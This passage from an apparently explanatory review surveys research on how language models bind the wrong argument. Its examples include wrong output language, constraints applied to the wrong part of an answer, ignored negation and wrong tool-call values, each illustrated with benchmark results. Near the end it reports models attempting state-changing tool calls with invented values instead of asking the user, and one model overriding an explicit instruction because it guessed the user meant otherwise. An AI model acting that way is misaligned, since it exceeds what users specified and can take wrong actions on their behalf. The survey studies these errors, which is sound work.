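| Cuts tied to China's economic output | Right meaning, in Chinese | Correct, in French |
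| A disease outbreak in India | Right meaning, in Spanish | Correct, in French |
| Simon's work before *The Simpsons* | Correct, in French | "Vrai" |

In the three errors in the middle column, the model performed the right task with the wrong argument. Both Chinese outputs came from sentences about China, so the model may guess the language from a sentence's topic when nothing else specifies it, though two examples aren't enough to establish that.

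In the last column, the model translated three times out of five, though it should have had no reason to if the language heads carried only the language. The heads' average outputs come from prompts that demonstrate translation, so those outputs may carry some of the task too. Alternatively, a translation may be the most natural French reply to an English sentence. Lasnier and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate failures, so the counts are not error rates.

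For the opposite test, they told the model to translate and set the outputs of the chosen heads to zero.

| Direction | Without 1% of heads, for language | Without 1% of heads, for translation |
|---|---|---|
| Out of English | Quality collapses, and the model mixes languages within a sentence | Quality falls more gradually, and the model often repeats the source or translates badly |
| Into English | Quality falls gradually, and the output stays in English | Quality falls sharply, and the output stays in English |

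Removing random heads did much less damage. Without the language heads, one French translation switched to Spanish at "dióxido de carbono" and then to English at "per unit of GDP". It had begun in French, so the model had not lost the instruction entirely. Without the translation heads, the model reduced two sentences about the scientific method to one French sentence saying that science aims to understand the world.

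Lasnier and colleagues attribute the difference between directions to training data that is mostly English. The model writes English by default and needs the language heads only to override that default.

This comes closer to a double dissociation between task and argument than Kim's patching experiments do, because removing each set of heads causes a different kind of failure. The dissociation is still incomplete, because a model that repeats its English source has failed at both jobs. A translation with the right meaning in the wrong language also scores near zero on BLEU, so we can't tell from a low score alone which job failed.

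### Does a translation vector contain the language?

If the two jobs are separate, a vector for translating should work with any target language. Lasnier and colleagues tested this by combining language vectors from one direction with translation vectors from another. Translation quality hardly changed, except with Wolof, which the model writes poorly.

The vectors fit this result. The top translation head's average outputs for different translation directions were very similar, with cosine similarities mostly between 0.7 and 0.9 (1 means the vectors point the same way). The top language head's average outputs were similar mainly when the target language was the same. Portuguese and Spanish were among the exceptions, which might make them easier to confuse, but nobody tested this. When converted into words in Gemma 3 4B, the Portuguese language vector gave "Brazilian", "Portuguese" and "Brazil",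 and the Swahili one gave "Tanzania" and "Kenya". The translation vectors gave a jumble of words and fragments from many languages.

Function vectors raise the same question. *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors* took vectors from English–French, English–German and English–Spanish word pairs in three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. It then added each vector to prompts with a single English word and no demonstrations, and recorded the right translation's rank among all possible next tokens.

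The average rank improved in all ten languages tested. The gains were largest for Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Japanese and Russian, whose translations had the worst ranks to begin with. For "password" in Gemma-2-2B, the probability of the Italian "parola" rose by 11.2 points, the Spanish "contraseña" by 2.9 and the Russian "пароль" by 0.7. Deleting the vector's direction from the model's activity made the ranks worse in languages other than the one the vector came from. With this change, accuracy on unrelated benchmarks shifted by at most 3 points.

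Much of what a French function vector contains is therefore a general push towards translation, but it may also contain something specific to French. A vector could improve the rank in every language and still favour French, and Todd and colleagues' English-to-French vector did make GPT-J write "tous les jours". A better rank doesn't guarantee a correct answer either, since a word that moves from 10,000th place to 5,000th counts as a large gain.

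The method for selecting heads will also tend to pass over those that supply only the language. To find heads for English to French, researchers shuffle the French words among the demonstrations. The answers no longer match the questions, but they are all still French, much as in Lasnier and colleagues' prompts with scrambled meaning, so a head that supplies only the language has nothing to restore. That may be why so many of the ten highest-ranked heads were common to all the directions compared: eight in Gemma-2-2B, seven in Llama-3.2-3B and six in Tiny Aya.

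### The Language Confusion Benchmark

Outside the laboratory, nobody removes a model's language heads, but models still answer in the wrong language. Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, named the problem *language confusion* and built a benchmark for it in 15 languages. In the monolingual setting, a user writes in one language and implicitly expects an answer in the same one. In the cross-lingual setting, an English prompt asks for an answer in another language, so the language is an explicit argument. There are three scores:

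- **Line-level pass rate:** the share of responses in which every line is in the right language.
- **Word-level pass rate:** the share of those responses that also contain no stray foreign words. For languages such as Arabic or Chinese, the test looks for English words. For languages in the Latin script, it looks only for characters from other scripts.
- **Language confusion pass rate:** the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low.

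The line-level results from 2024 are now mainly of historical interest:

| Model | Monolingual (%) | Cross-lingual (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 46.0 | 30.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 99.0 | 81.4 |
| GPT-4o | 98.9 | 92.4 |
| Command R+, August 2024 version | 99.3 | 95.4 |

Llama 3 failed despite being capable of the task. On six languages, including Arabic and Korean, the base model had a monolingual pass rate of 94.7 per cent, while the version trained to follow instructions had 12.1 per cent. Marchisio and colleagues blame instruction training that was mostly in English, and their experiments support this. When they trained the base version of Command R on English instructions alone, its monolingual pass rate fell from 86.2 to 77.8 per cent.

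A whole answer in English when the user asked for Korean is a misbinding in the wider sense, but a single English word in a Chinese answer may have a different cause. Marchisio and colleagues examined 15 Chinese responses from Command R and found nine places where it switched to English. The model was unusually uncertain at those points, where entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, averaged 1.23, compared with 0.36 elsewhere. In one case, "called" was only the third most likely token, with a 22 per cent chance, and random sampling selected it. Always taking the most likely token gave a word-level pass rate of 97.2 per cent, compared with 86.5 per cent under more random sampling. In cases like these, the model had probably bound the language correctly, and sampling then selected an English word by chance.

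### Separating the roles of language in MTM-Bench

Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models with MTM-Bench, a benchmark they introduced in *Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution*. It separately varies the language of the instruction, the source text and the required answer. Using English, Spanish and Chinese gives 27 combinations, and each of 20 models answered 90 items in every combination. The items ask a model to recognise a writer's real opinion behind irony, extract the final value after several corrections, or describe an update such as a change of room. Zhan and colleagues score meaning and language separately, so they can tell when a model gives a correct answer in the wrong language.

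| What differs | Example (instruction, text, answer) | Combinations | Wrong meaning (%) | Wrong language (%) | Everything right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Spanish, Spanish, Spanish | 3 | 8.0 | 2.5 | 82.9 |
| Only the instruction | English, Spanish, Spanish | 6 | 9.1 | 6.1 | 79.5 |
| Only the text | Spanish, English, Spanish | 6 | 11.0 | 8.7 | 74.6 |
| Only the answer | English, English, Spanish | 6 | 12.0 | 14.0 | 69.4 |
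| All three | Spanish, English, Chinese | 6 | 12.2 | 12.9 | 70.5 |

The last column also requires the answer to obey format rules, such as using one sentence.

Models are most likely to use the wrong language when the whole prompt is in one language and the answer must be in another. A third language in the prompt adds no further difficulty on average, although seven of the 20 models did worse with it. Models used the wrong language in 3.5 per cent of cases when the answer had to be in English, 11.0 per cent when it had to be in Spanish and 14.0 per cent when it had to be in Chinese. This fits the suggestion from the experiments on language heads that English is the default.

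In one item that required a Chinese answer, some models correctly described the change of plan, but in Spanish. Many of the failures are milder. The scoring is so strict that "Room 327" in a Chinese answer counts as wrong because "Room" should be translated. In answers that had to be in Chinese, an average of only 6.7 per cent of the scored words and numbers were in the wrong language, so a good part of the 14.0 per cent must be mixed answers.

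Zhan and colleagues also rescored some of the room-change items with a more lenient rule. The share that were fully correct rose from 55.0 to 63.7 per cent for Spanish, but only from 52.5 to 52.7 per cent for Chinese. English scored 90.3 per cent under both rules, so strict scoring doesn't explain most of the gap between English and the other two languages.

Across all the combinations, the rate of wrong-language answers ranged from 4.2 per cent for Qwen3.5-Plus to 20.9 per cent for Llama 3. It was 5.1 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 7.0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Today's leading models are newer and may do better. The team also had no native or near-native Spanish speaker to check the Spanish items.

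### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to name the language in the prompt. Ukarapol, Sarapat and Chukamphaeng (2026), in *Language-Aware Token Boosting*, asked the older Llama 3 8B to summarise news articles in eight languages. When the prompt was written in the right language but didn't name it, the model used the wrong language more than 90 per cent of the time for seven of the eight languages. When the prompt named the language, the rate fell to between 0.2 and 27.3 per cent.

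Their own method needs no training. It adds a constant, α, to the score of every token in the target language's script before the model picks each token. For Chinese, 9.1 per cent of summaries were in the wrong language when the prompt named the language, and none were with boosting. For Korean, the figures were 27.3 and 10.4 per cent. The summaries were about as good as before. A second version boosts tokens only when the model's scores don't clearly favour one script, so that the model can still write foreign names. It was nearly as effective but generated text about a quarter more slowly.

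Other methods retrain the model. In *TLPO*, Choo, Lee and colleagues (2026) generate a response and find the first token in the wrong language. They take the model's 16 most likely tokens at that point and train it to make those that lead to the wrong language less likely and the others more likely. They don't train on the rest of the response, which should protect the model's other abilities. They tested this on four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, in Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

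| Training | Clean responses, English allowed (%) | Accuracy on other tasks (%) | Clean responses, English forbidden (%) | Accuracy on other tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7 | 58.4 | 63.3 | 58.2 |
| On example responses | 99.1 | 50.7 | 47.2 | 50.7 |
| On pairs of better and worse responses (DPO) | 98.3 | 55.9 | 72.7 | 54.6 |
| TLPO | 99.2 | 58.1 | 77.6 | 56.2 |

When English was allowed, TLPO removed about three quarters of the confused responses with almost no loss of accuracy. But this measure ignores English, so an answer entirely in English would apparently pass, even though that is one of the most common language errors. When English was forbidden, more than a fifth of the responses still failed after training. That rule is too strict, because it also penalises ordinary abbreviations and technical terms.

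None of this would do much for the note that should be in Portuguese and comes back in Spanish. Ukarapol and colleagues' method raises the score of every token in the Latin script by the same amount, and they show that this leaves the odds between any two boosted tokens unchanged:

```
P′(m) / P′(n) = e^(score of m + α) / e^(score of n + α)
              = e^(score of m) / e^(score of n)
              = P(m) / P(n)
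```

If m is a Portuguese word and n a Spanish one, boosting both does not help. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) adds a small network to filter out unsuitable tokens as the model writes, but it also works by script and cannot separate Spanish from English. Choo and colleagues detect errors from the characters in each word, so they too would miss most Spanish words in a Portuguese answer.

Changes to the prompt don't have this limit. Marchisio and colleagues found that Command R answered in the right language about 85 per cent of the time when the language request stood alone at the start or end of the prompt, but only 69 per cent of the time when it was part of another sentence, as in "Write an essay in Korean". Adding one worked example raised the 69 per cent to 80.6 per cent.

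Training on more languages helped only when the prompt left the reply language implicit. When Marchisio and colleagues added multilingual examples to the English ones, making a mixture that was 90 per cent English, the monolingual pass rate rose from 77.8 to 98.3 per cent. The cross-lingual rate, for prompts that name the language, stayed at 78 per cent. They suggest that cross-lingual performance depends on learning to follow an English instruction such as "Reply in French".

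## Constraints that are dropped, altered or applied to the wrong thing

The output language is one of many constraints that a user can put on an answer. Others set its length, its format or the words it must avoid. Suppose a user asks for "exactly three titles for this note, as bullet points, and a sentence explaining the choice". A model that writes good titles can still get the constraints wrong in three ways:

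| Error | Example | Misbinding? |
|---|---|---|
| The constraint is dropped | The titles come in a paragraph, with no bullets anywhere | No, because the slot stays empty |
| The value is wrong | Five bulleted titles | Yes |
| The constraint lands on the wrong part | The titles come in a paragraph and the explanation in bullets | Yes |

Most tests can't show whether a model dropped a constraint, altered it or applied it to the wrong thing. IFEval, a standard benchmark from 2023, uses code to check 25 types of constraint, such as a word limit or a ban on commas, and the code returns only a pass or a fail. Someone has to read the failed responses to tell the errors apart, or design prompts in which each error produces a different output.

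### Adding a second task

*Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) added another task to each of 90 IFEval prompts, most of which were small writing tasks with a constraint. Code scored the constraint and the added task separately. The table shows the percentage of responses that met the constraint.

| Added task | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.1 | 89.3 | 88.9 |
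| A trivia question | 82.2 | 83.0 | 87.8 |
| One grade-school maths problem | 83.6 | 78.5 | 81.9 |
| Three maths problems | 71.1 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| Five maths problems | 66.7 | 72.2 | 70.4 |
| A news article to summarise | 77.5 | 78.9 | 86.8 |

Mittal calls these failures forgetting, by analogy with people who forget to do something they had planned. Mittal read all 187 responses in which the model got the added task right but broke a constraint it had met without that task, and most of them don't look like plain forgetting.

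| What went wrong | Responses |
|---|---|
| The model kept to the constraint in one task and lapsed in the other | 55 |
| It used the required format for the first task and a different one for the second | 51 |
| It wrote the required ending, then carried on | 44 |
| It applied a constraint on the whole response to one section | 19 |
| It left out required words or missed the length | 18 |

About nine in ten failures belong to the first four groups, in which the model typically obeyed the constraint in part of its response. For example, DeepSeek rewrote a sentence without commas, as instructed, but then used two commas in the arithmetic. This error is closer to applying a constraint to the wrong part than to dropping it.

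Some of the failures are arguably not errors. One prompt asked for exactly three names for a dog, as bullet points, and then posed a problem about balloons. o4-mini gave three names and worked out the sum in four lines that began with dashes. The code counted seven list items, so the model appeared to have used the wrong number. Another prompt said to finish a song with "Peace!" and add no words after it, then asked for a summary of an article. The model ended the song correctly and then wrote the summary. In both prompts, it is unclear how much of the response the constraint covers, and this ambiguity accounts for part of the drop. It may also explain why compliance with required endings fell so much (by 50 points for DeepSeek with one maths problem) while compliance with bans on particular words hardly fell, though there were only six prompts of each type.

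Mittal then tried putting the constraint under a prominent heading and closing with a reminder to follow all the formatting instructions. Compliance rose to between 90 and 100 per cent. But this version also left out the original writing task, so the model had less to do and it was clear what the constraint covered. A further experiment, with one to five constraints per prompt and only ten prompts per condition, changed just the closing reminder. On average, the reminder raised the share of responses that met every constraint by 5.8 points for o4-mini, 2.5 for Llama and 1.7 for DeepSeek, but in some conditions it lowered that share by 20 points or more.

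When given five constraints and three maths problems, o4-mini met all five constraints 32.5 per cent of the time. Some decline is inevitable as constraints are added, since a model that meets each of five independent constraints 90 per cent of the time will meet all of them only 59 per cent of the time. Combining a word limit with a set number of bullets was particularly hard, and scores were 15 to 22 points lower than for the average pair. A pass-or-fail score can't show whether a model swapped the two numbers, using the word limit as the bullet count and vice versa.

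Constraints can also make a model worse at the task. In Mittal's like-for-like comparisons, adding a constraint lowered accuracy by 3 to 11 points on maths and 6 to 10 on multiple-choice questions. On a single maths problem, for example, o4-mini's accuracy fell from 93.3 to 85.9 per cent. Mittal's most striking figure, a fall from 93 to 27 per cent for o4-mini on maths, compares one problem without a constraint to three problems with a constraint. It is weak evidence of the constraint's effect, because there is no score for three problems without a constraint and o4-mini did better on five problems (53.7 per cent) than on three.

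### Prompts that differ in a detail

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, built IFEval++, a benchmark that adds nine close variants to each of IFEval's 541 prompts. Three reword the prompt, three add a compatible constraint, and three change a detail, for example from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words". A model gets credit for a group only if it passes every prompt in it.

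| Model | Original alone (%) | With rewordings (%) | With extra constraints (%) | With changed details (%) | All ten (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9 | 90.4 | 86.5 | 88.7 | 78.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1 | 88.9 | 80.0 | 80.6 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0 | 41.4 | 33.3 | 34.2 | 22.2 |

The last column is bound to be lower than the first. If GPT-5 failed each prompt independently 4.1 per cent of the time, it would pass all ten only 66 per cent of the time, so its failures must cluster in certain groups. The middle columns are more informative. Llama copes better with new wording than with a new requirement, losing about 3 points when the wording changes and more than 11 when a detail does.

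A model that misses a word limit may still have bound the right value. In a pilot test on Qwen3-8B, Dong, Zhang and colleagues varied the word limit in 48 prompts from 50 to 800 in steps of ten. The model failed many prompts at "at most 610" that it had passed at "at most 600". A model that mistakenly kept to 600 would have passed both, so poor control of length is the more likely cause. For constraints that code can check, a simple remedy is to generate several responses and keep one that passes. With three attempts per prompt, Qwen3-4B beat Llama 3.3 70B's single-attempt score.

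Models can lose accuracy because of how they handle the labels on multiple-choice answers. Lim and Lim (2025), in *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, gave 20 open models the same questions with different labels. Average accuracy was 63 per cent with numbers, 42 per cent with letters and 33 per cent with Roman numerals. A 14-billion-parameter Phi-3 model scored 64 per cent with numbers and zero with the other two, while the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored about 79 per cent with all three. Only the bare label counted as correct, so "A. Bladder" was marked wrong even if A was the right answer.

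### An instruction against an established pattern

A wrong value is easier to trace if the experimenter puts it in the prompt. Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, told models to translate every question into Russian, then inserted up to 50 earlier turns in which the assistant had translated into French. A French translation is the right task with the wrong value, while an answer in English would mean that the model had dropped the instruction. They tested 13 models and 16 instructions, but gave three of the instructions to only three models. Some instructions set a programming language or a tone. Others required a fixed reply, such as "USA" when the earlier replies had been "EU".

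| Model | Compliance, fixed reply (%) | Compliance, varied replies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 67 |
| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 10 | 57 |
| Hermes-4 70B, without reasoning | 2 | 4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1 | 32 |

These are averages over conversations with 1 to 50 opposing turns. The range of 1 to 99 per cent applies only to fixed replies. On tasks with varied replies, such as translation, compliance ranged from 4 to 70 per cent. Variety itself seems to help models keep following the instruction. When they had to write random facts about a set topic and ignore the question, they resisted the pattern at least as well as they did in translation. When they had to read each question and classify it in one word, they did about as badly as with a fixed reply.

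Compliance also depended on the content of the required sentence. Claude Opus 4.6 complied 87 per cent of the time when the sentence was true or expressed a liking for being helpful, but only 6 per cent of the time when it was false or expressed a dislike of being helpful.

Reasoning in writing before answering raised compliance on varied replies from 57 to 92 per cent for GPT-5.2 and from 4 to 60 per cent for Hermes-4. Hermes-4's reasoning shows two different kinds of failure. After 43 French translations, it noted that the instruction specified Russian, decided that the user had probably meant French, and answered in French. It had considered both languages and chosen one, and a user who has accepted 43 French translations may well want another. In a different conversation, it concluded that the answer should be "USA" and then wrote "EU". This looks more like a binding failure, because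 the model had just stated the right value. Agents may also tend to continue an earlier pattern when a user changes the task partway through.

### What "not" changes

If a model ignores the negation in "Do not delete the live database", it identifies the right operation and target but does what the user prohibited. Research on how language models process negation internally uses questions and statements instead of commands, so it applies to this case only indirectly.

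Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, extracted function vectors and task vectors from GPT-J and Qwen3-4B for two tasks: finding the negating word in a sentence, and finding its scope, the part of the sentence that it negates. In "I do not call customer service often", the scope is "call customer service often". On sentences that the models handled correctly with ten demonstrations, the best vectors restored 80 to 90 per cent of performance at finding the word, but only 0 to 50 per cent at finding the scope. The vectors apparently convey the first task much better than the second. Long answers may be part of the difficulty with scope, though results were in the same range when the models had to give only the scope's last word.

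Those vectors represent tasks *about* negation. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) examines how "not" affects another task by comparing ordinary questions with negated ones such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" When models had answered the ordinary question correctly, they gave the same answer to the negated one in 37 to 71 per cent of cases. The rate was 52 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5. People rarely ask such questions, so a model might reasonably treat the "not" as a mistake, and the rates may be lower for natural requests.

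When adding "not" to a question did change the answer, the new answer stayed in the right category, such as cities, 87 to 98 per cent of the time. In Gemma 3 12B, "not" moved the state at the last position in a similar direction for different questions, and subtracting that direction restored the original answer in up to 49 per cent of cases. In these questions, "not" left the representation of the category largely intact and mostly shifted the model's preference towards a favoured member of it, such as Paris.

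In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that models can register "not" and still answer wrongly. They used prompts such as "An animal that cannot fly is a", which a model might complete with "bird". Six open models preferred the right answer on 45 to 58 per cent of negated prompts, compared with 92 to 97 per cent of ordinary ones. Yet adding the negation shifted their preferences in the right direction at least 95 per cent of the time. Attention in later layers then shifted the answer back towards the familiar association. Switching off that attention raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 50.5 to 67.8 per cent, although Zhou and colleagues chose the starting layer based on results from the same prompts.

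The two teams disagree about the mechanism. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models mainly build a representation of the negated phrase, so that "not gas" promotes "solid", and that they suppress "gas" to a lesser extent. Yoon and colleagues find that models suppress the original answer and promote a default answer from the same category. This fails when the default is the original answer. The choice of prompts may explain the difference, since "not a gas" has natural alternatives, while "not Madrid" doesn't suggest any particular city.

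Robots receive negated commands, and *Tell Robot What Not to Do* (2026) points out that these are hard to learn from recorded movements that satisfy the instruction. It therefore adds layers that represent an instruction's content separately from whether it is negated, and leaves the model that carries out the movements unchanged.

### Is there one mechanism for following instructions?

If models used one mechanism to follow word limits, bans and negations, strengthening it might fix many constraint errors at once. Work from 2025 suggested that such a mechanism might exist. Heo and colleagues reported a direction in models' internal activity that predicts compliance, and Stolfo and colleagues improved compliance by steering that activity.

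Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026), in *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, argue that there is no such mechanism. They trained probes to tell responses that met a constraint from responses that didn't, on nine tasks from word counts to sentiment, in three models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Their argument rests on four results:

- A probe trained on all nine tasks did worse than specialist probes. In Llama 3.1 8B, its accuracy was 72 per cent, while the specialists averaged 76.
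- Specialist probes transferred to some other tasks but not to most.
- Removing the information that the general probe used had little effect on most specialists.
- Probes were near chance before the response began, then 85 to 95 per cent accurate during it. Rocchetti and Ferrara infer that models monitor a constraint as they write and don't plan for it.

The gap in the first result is small. The removal test measured the accuracy of other probes, not whether the model still obeyed, so it shows that the signs of compliance differ between tasks. This is weaker than showing that the model has no common mechanism for producing compliance. The timing result has a further problem because the responses came from a mix of existing datasets and generated text. If the model under study didn't write a response, its earlier state could hardly predict whether that response would comply.

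Some evidence also counts against the timing claim. Dong, Zhang and colleagues trained probes to predict whether two Qwen models would pass, using the last token of the prompt, before the models had written anything. The AUROC was 0.76, meaning the probes scored a random success above a random failure 76 per cent of the time (guessing would give 50). But the probes may only have detected which prompts were hard, so this doesn't establish that the models were planning.

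A single fix for every constraint therefore looks unlikely, though these experiments don't rule it out. Training on one kind of constraint does seem to improve performance on similar ones. Training Qwen2.5-7B on general instruction data slightly lowered its IFEval++ score, while training it on other variants of the same IFEval prompts raised the score. Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B on negated questions from one dataset, and the share of its answers that changed when a question was negated rose from 47 to 85 per cent on five other datasets. Neither experiment tested whether learning to handle "not" also helps a model keep to a word limit, so a developer who fixes one kind of constraint still has to test the others.

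## Tool calls with the right function and the wrong values

An agent sends a message or deletes a file by making a *tool call*, a structured request to run a named function with specified arguments. As with intents and slots, a program can score the function name separately from the argument values. Each function has a *schema*, a machine-readable list of its arguments that gives each one's type and whether it is required.

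Suppose the translated note is ready to send. In the user's contacts, Ana Lopes is number 1042 and Ana Lima is number 1043. The schema requires a whole number for the recipient.

```
Correct:          send_message(recipient_id = 1042, text = "...")
Wrong function:   save_draft(recipient_id = 1042, text = "...")
Malformed field:  send_message(recipient_id = "Ana Lopes", text = "...")
Wrong value:      send_message(recipient_id = 1043, text = "...")
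```

A schema check rejects the malformed call before it runs, even though the model arguably bound the right person and only wrote the value in the wrong form. The last call passes the check, and the note goes to Ana Lima.

Researchers classify these errors in different ways. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) uses the checker from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard benchmark for tool calls. *CRITICTOOL* (Huang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) and *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains* (Xiong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) use their own lists of error types, based on the mistakes of older models.

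| Error | Yeats and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Xiong, Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong function from the list | No separate class | Tool selection | Not covered |
| Required field left out | Missing parameter | Parameter key | Missing information |
| Wrong type or format | Type error | Parameter value | Specification mismatch |
| Well formed but wrong | Incorrect value | Parameter value | Task deviation |

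The third column groups malformed values with well-formed but wrong ones, so a count of "parameter value" errors can't show how many of those calls would have passed a schema check. Xiong, Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a request about Australia. The value "Australia" fails because the tool expects an abbreviation, while "US" has the right form but is the wrong country.

### ParamBench

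Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Getting the Parameters Right*, built a benchmark called ParamBench that tests only the arguments. It has 1,022 instances based on 81 APIs (interfaces through which programs call a service) for managing cloud networks. Each instance gives the model an instruction, the right function with its schema, and the results of earlier calls. The model only has to fill in the fields. Three things make this difficult:

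- **Nesting.** A value may belong in a list inside an object inside another list, and the model has to put it at the right depth.
- **Fields that depend on each other.** For example, `NextHopId` is required only when `NextHopType` is "RouterInterface". API developers usually explain such rules in prose and leave them out of the schema.
- **Values from earlier calls.** The model may have to find a network's ID in a result with dozens of fields, then copy it into the right place.

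In one instance, a user asks for a database's performance curves from 03:00 to 09:00 Beijing time "today". The model has to take the database's ID from one earlier result, work out the date from another, convert the times to UTC and choose three metrics that fit the symptoms. Copying the wrong ID would be misbinding, but getting the time difference wrong would be a calculation error.

A fixed rule sorts the instances into five levels of difficulty, which contain 102, 198, 208, 256 and 258 instances. The levels are only a rough guide. As published, the rule assigns level 5 only to calls nested at least three deep, but the database instance is labelled level 5 and its answer has no nesting. The rule also moves a call nested exactly three deep from level 5 to level 4 if its fields depend on each other, although this dependence should make the call harder.

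Yu and colleagues report results by level only for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. After training on labelled examples, it got 85 per cent of level 1 calls entirely right, but almost none at level 5. Their method, which uses a probe to select training data and choose among answers, added 12 points at level 5. For frontier models, they give overall scores on ParamBench and on NESTFUL, a benchmark in which the result of one call feeds into another. A call counts as correct only if every field is right.

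| Model | ParamBench, no examples (%) | ParamBench, three examples (%) | NESTFUL, no examples (%) | NESTFUL, three examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.4 | 34.5 | 33.4 | 42.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.4 | 41.3 | 28.2 | 32.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 36.5 | 38.9 | 27.8 | 36.6 |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | 39.2 | 39.2 | 27.4 | 31.0 |

Many of the failed calls must have been mostly right. When Yu and colleagues gave credit for individual fields, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 78.5 on ParamBench with three examples, more than twice its score for whole calls. The NESTFUL scores without examples may also understate what the models can do. The prompt required them to refer to earlier results in the notation shown in the examples or context, and without examples they had only the context to infer it from.

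In a preliminary audit of seven frontier models, a schema check would have caught only 2.1 per cent of the failed calls. The rest were well formed but contained wrong values. Some of these failures were calculation mistakes rather than misbindings, and others may have been acceptable answers that differed from the reference.

Schema errors are more common when a model doesn't know the expected format. On Yu and colleagues' version of the Berkeley tests, GPT-5.4 got 5.7 per cent of calls right without examples because it failed to produce calls the software could read. With three examples, it got 61.6 per cent right. Unfamiliar tools can also cause schema errors. In *AgentEscapeBench* (2026), GPT-5 left out a required field an average of 8.7 times per task at one difficulty level.

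### How often the value is what goes wrong

Yeats and colleagues, who mainly wanted to detect errors with probes, gave 18 open models 750 single requests from the Berkeley leaderboard. The table shows five of the models' errors as a percentage of all requests.

| Model | All errors | Wrong value | Wrong type | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| watt-tool-70B | 8.8 | 4.1 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.5 | 4.8 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
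| Qwen3-8B | 11.2 | 5.5 | 4.1 | 1.6 |
| Phi-4 | 14.4 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 8.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.9 | 7.2 | 37.1 | 2.7 |

Wrong values were the most common kind of error for 13 of the 18 models. Syntax errors were the most common for most of the others, and type errors for Llama 3.1 8B. But 550 of the 750 requests came with only one function, so the models had few chances to choose the wrong one. On about 35,800 requests from another dataset, type errors almost disappeared for Qwen3-8B, and wrong values made up 72 per cent of its errors.

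The pattern also appears in speech. In *From Text to Voice*, Laskar, Fu and colleagues (2026) converted written requests from Confetti, a benchmark of tool calls in conversations, into synthetic speech. They then examined requests that a model had handled perfectly as text but got wrong as speech.

| Model | Wrong value (%) | Wrong fields (%) | Wrong tool (%) | Wrong decision about using a tool (%) |
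|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live | 57.2 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 25.8 |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 54.3 | 2.8 | 5.5 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 39.5 | 14.6 | 15.5 | 30.4 |

Wrong values are the largest class for all three, but some are mishearings. If a model hears "Lima" when the user says "Lopes", it may still assign that name to the right field. The "wrong fields" column, however, includes misbinding, where the model assigned a value to the wrong field.

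*Agent Seer* (2026), which generates test scenarios for agents, attributed 223 of 360 argument failures mainly to inaccurate values and 35 to format. *Taxi* (2026) used a model to look for mistakes in 11,760 steps by agents searching code for security flaws. It found wrong tool arguments in 8.7 of every 1,000 steps for Claude models and 19.3 for Gemini 3. This category is much broader than misbinding, since it includes file paths that don't exist and requests to read a large file without specifying which lines.

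### When the choice of tool is the larger problem

A model with a handful of functions to choose from usually picks the right one, but when the list is very long, choosing the wrong one becomes the more common error. In tests of *ToolWeaver* (2026), a method for choosing among about 47,000 APIs, the wrong tool accounted for 71 per cent of errors in the simplest setting and 95 per cent in the most complex. Parameter errors fell to 4.9 per cent of the total in the most complex setting, mainly because the model seldom chose the right tool. A call is classed as a parameter error only if it can't be read, lacks a field or causes a runtime error, so a well-formed call with the wrong value wouldn't be included.

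Changes to the available tools also cause errors. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) modified the tools on 123 servers to imitate real updates. Task performance fell by 13.7 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 14.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and planning and reasoning errors increased greatly. Adding or changing tools hurt performance most, while removing redundant ones made little difference.

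Models can also call a tool when they should have replied or asked a question. In their synthesis, Albayaydh and colleagues report that models are fairly good at choosing a function for a single request, but considerably worse when they must also decide whether to call one. Laskar and colleagues tested this decision separately with spoken requests. Qwen3-Omni was right in 92.7 per cent of the cases that required a call, but in only 43.9 per cent of those that didn't. GPT-Realtime-1.5 was more balanced, at 85.2 and 73.1 per cent.

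### Invented values and misbound values

One part of the Berkeley leaderboard tests whether models invent missing values. Each test is a complete conversation with one value removed from what the user says, such as which stock to buy, so the model should ask for it. *Asking Earns Nothing* (Liu and Han, 2026) measured how often models instead attempted a call that would change something, such as placing an order.

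| Model | Usual prompt (%) | Prompt with an added instruction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4 | 22.8, when told not to ask questions |
| Gemma 4 31B | 21.7 | 12.0, when told to ask before guessing |

These rates only approximate how often models invent values. Some of the calls carry out another part of the request that doesn't need the missing value, while a model that looks something up with a guessed value doesn't count as having acted.

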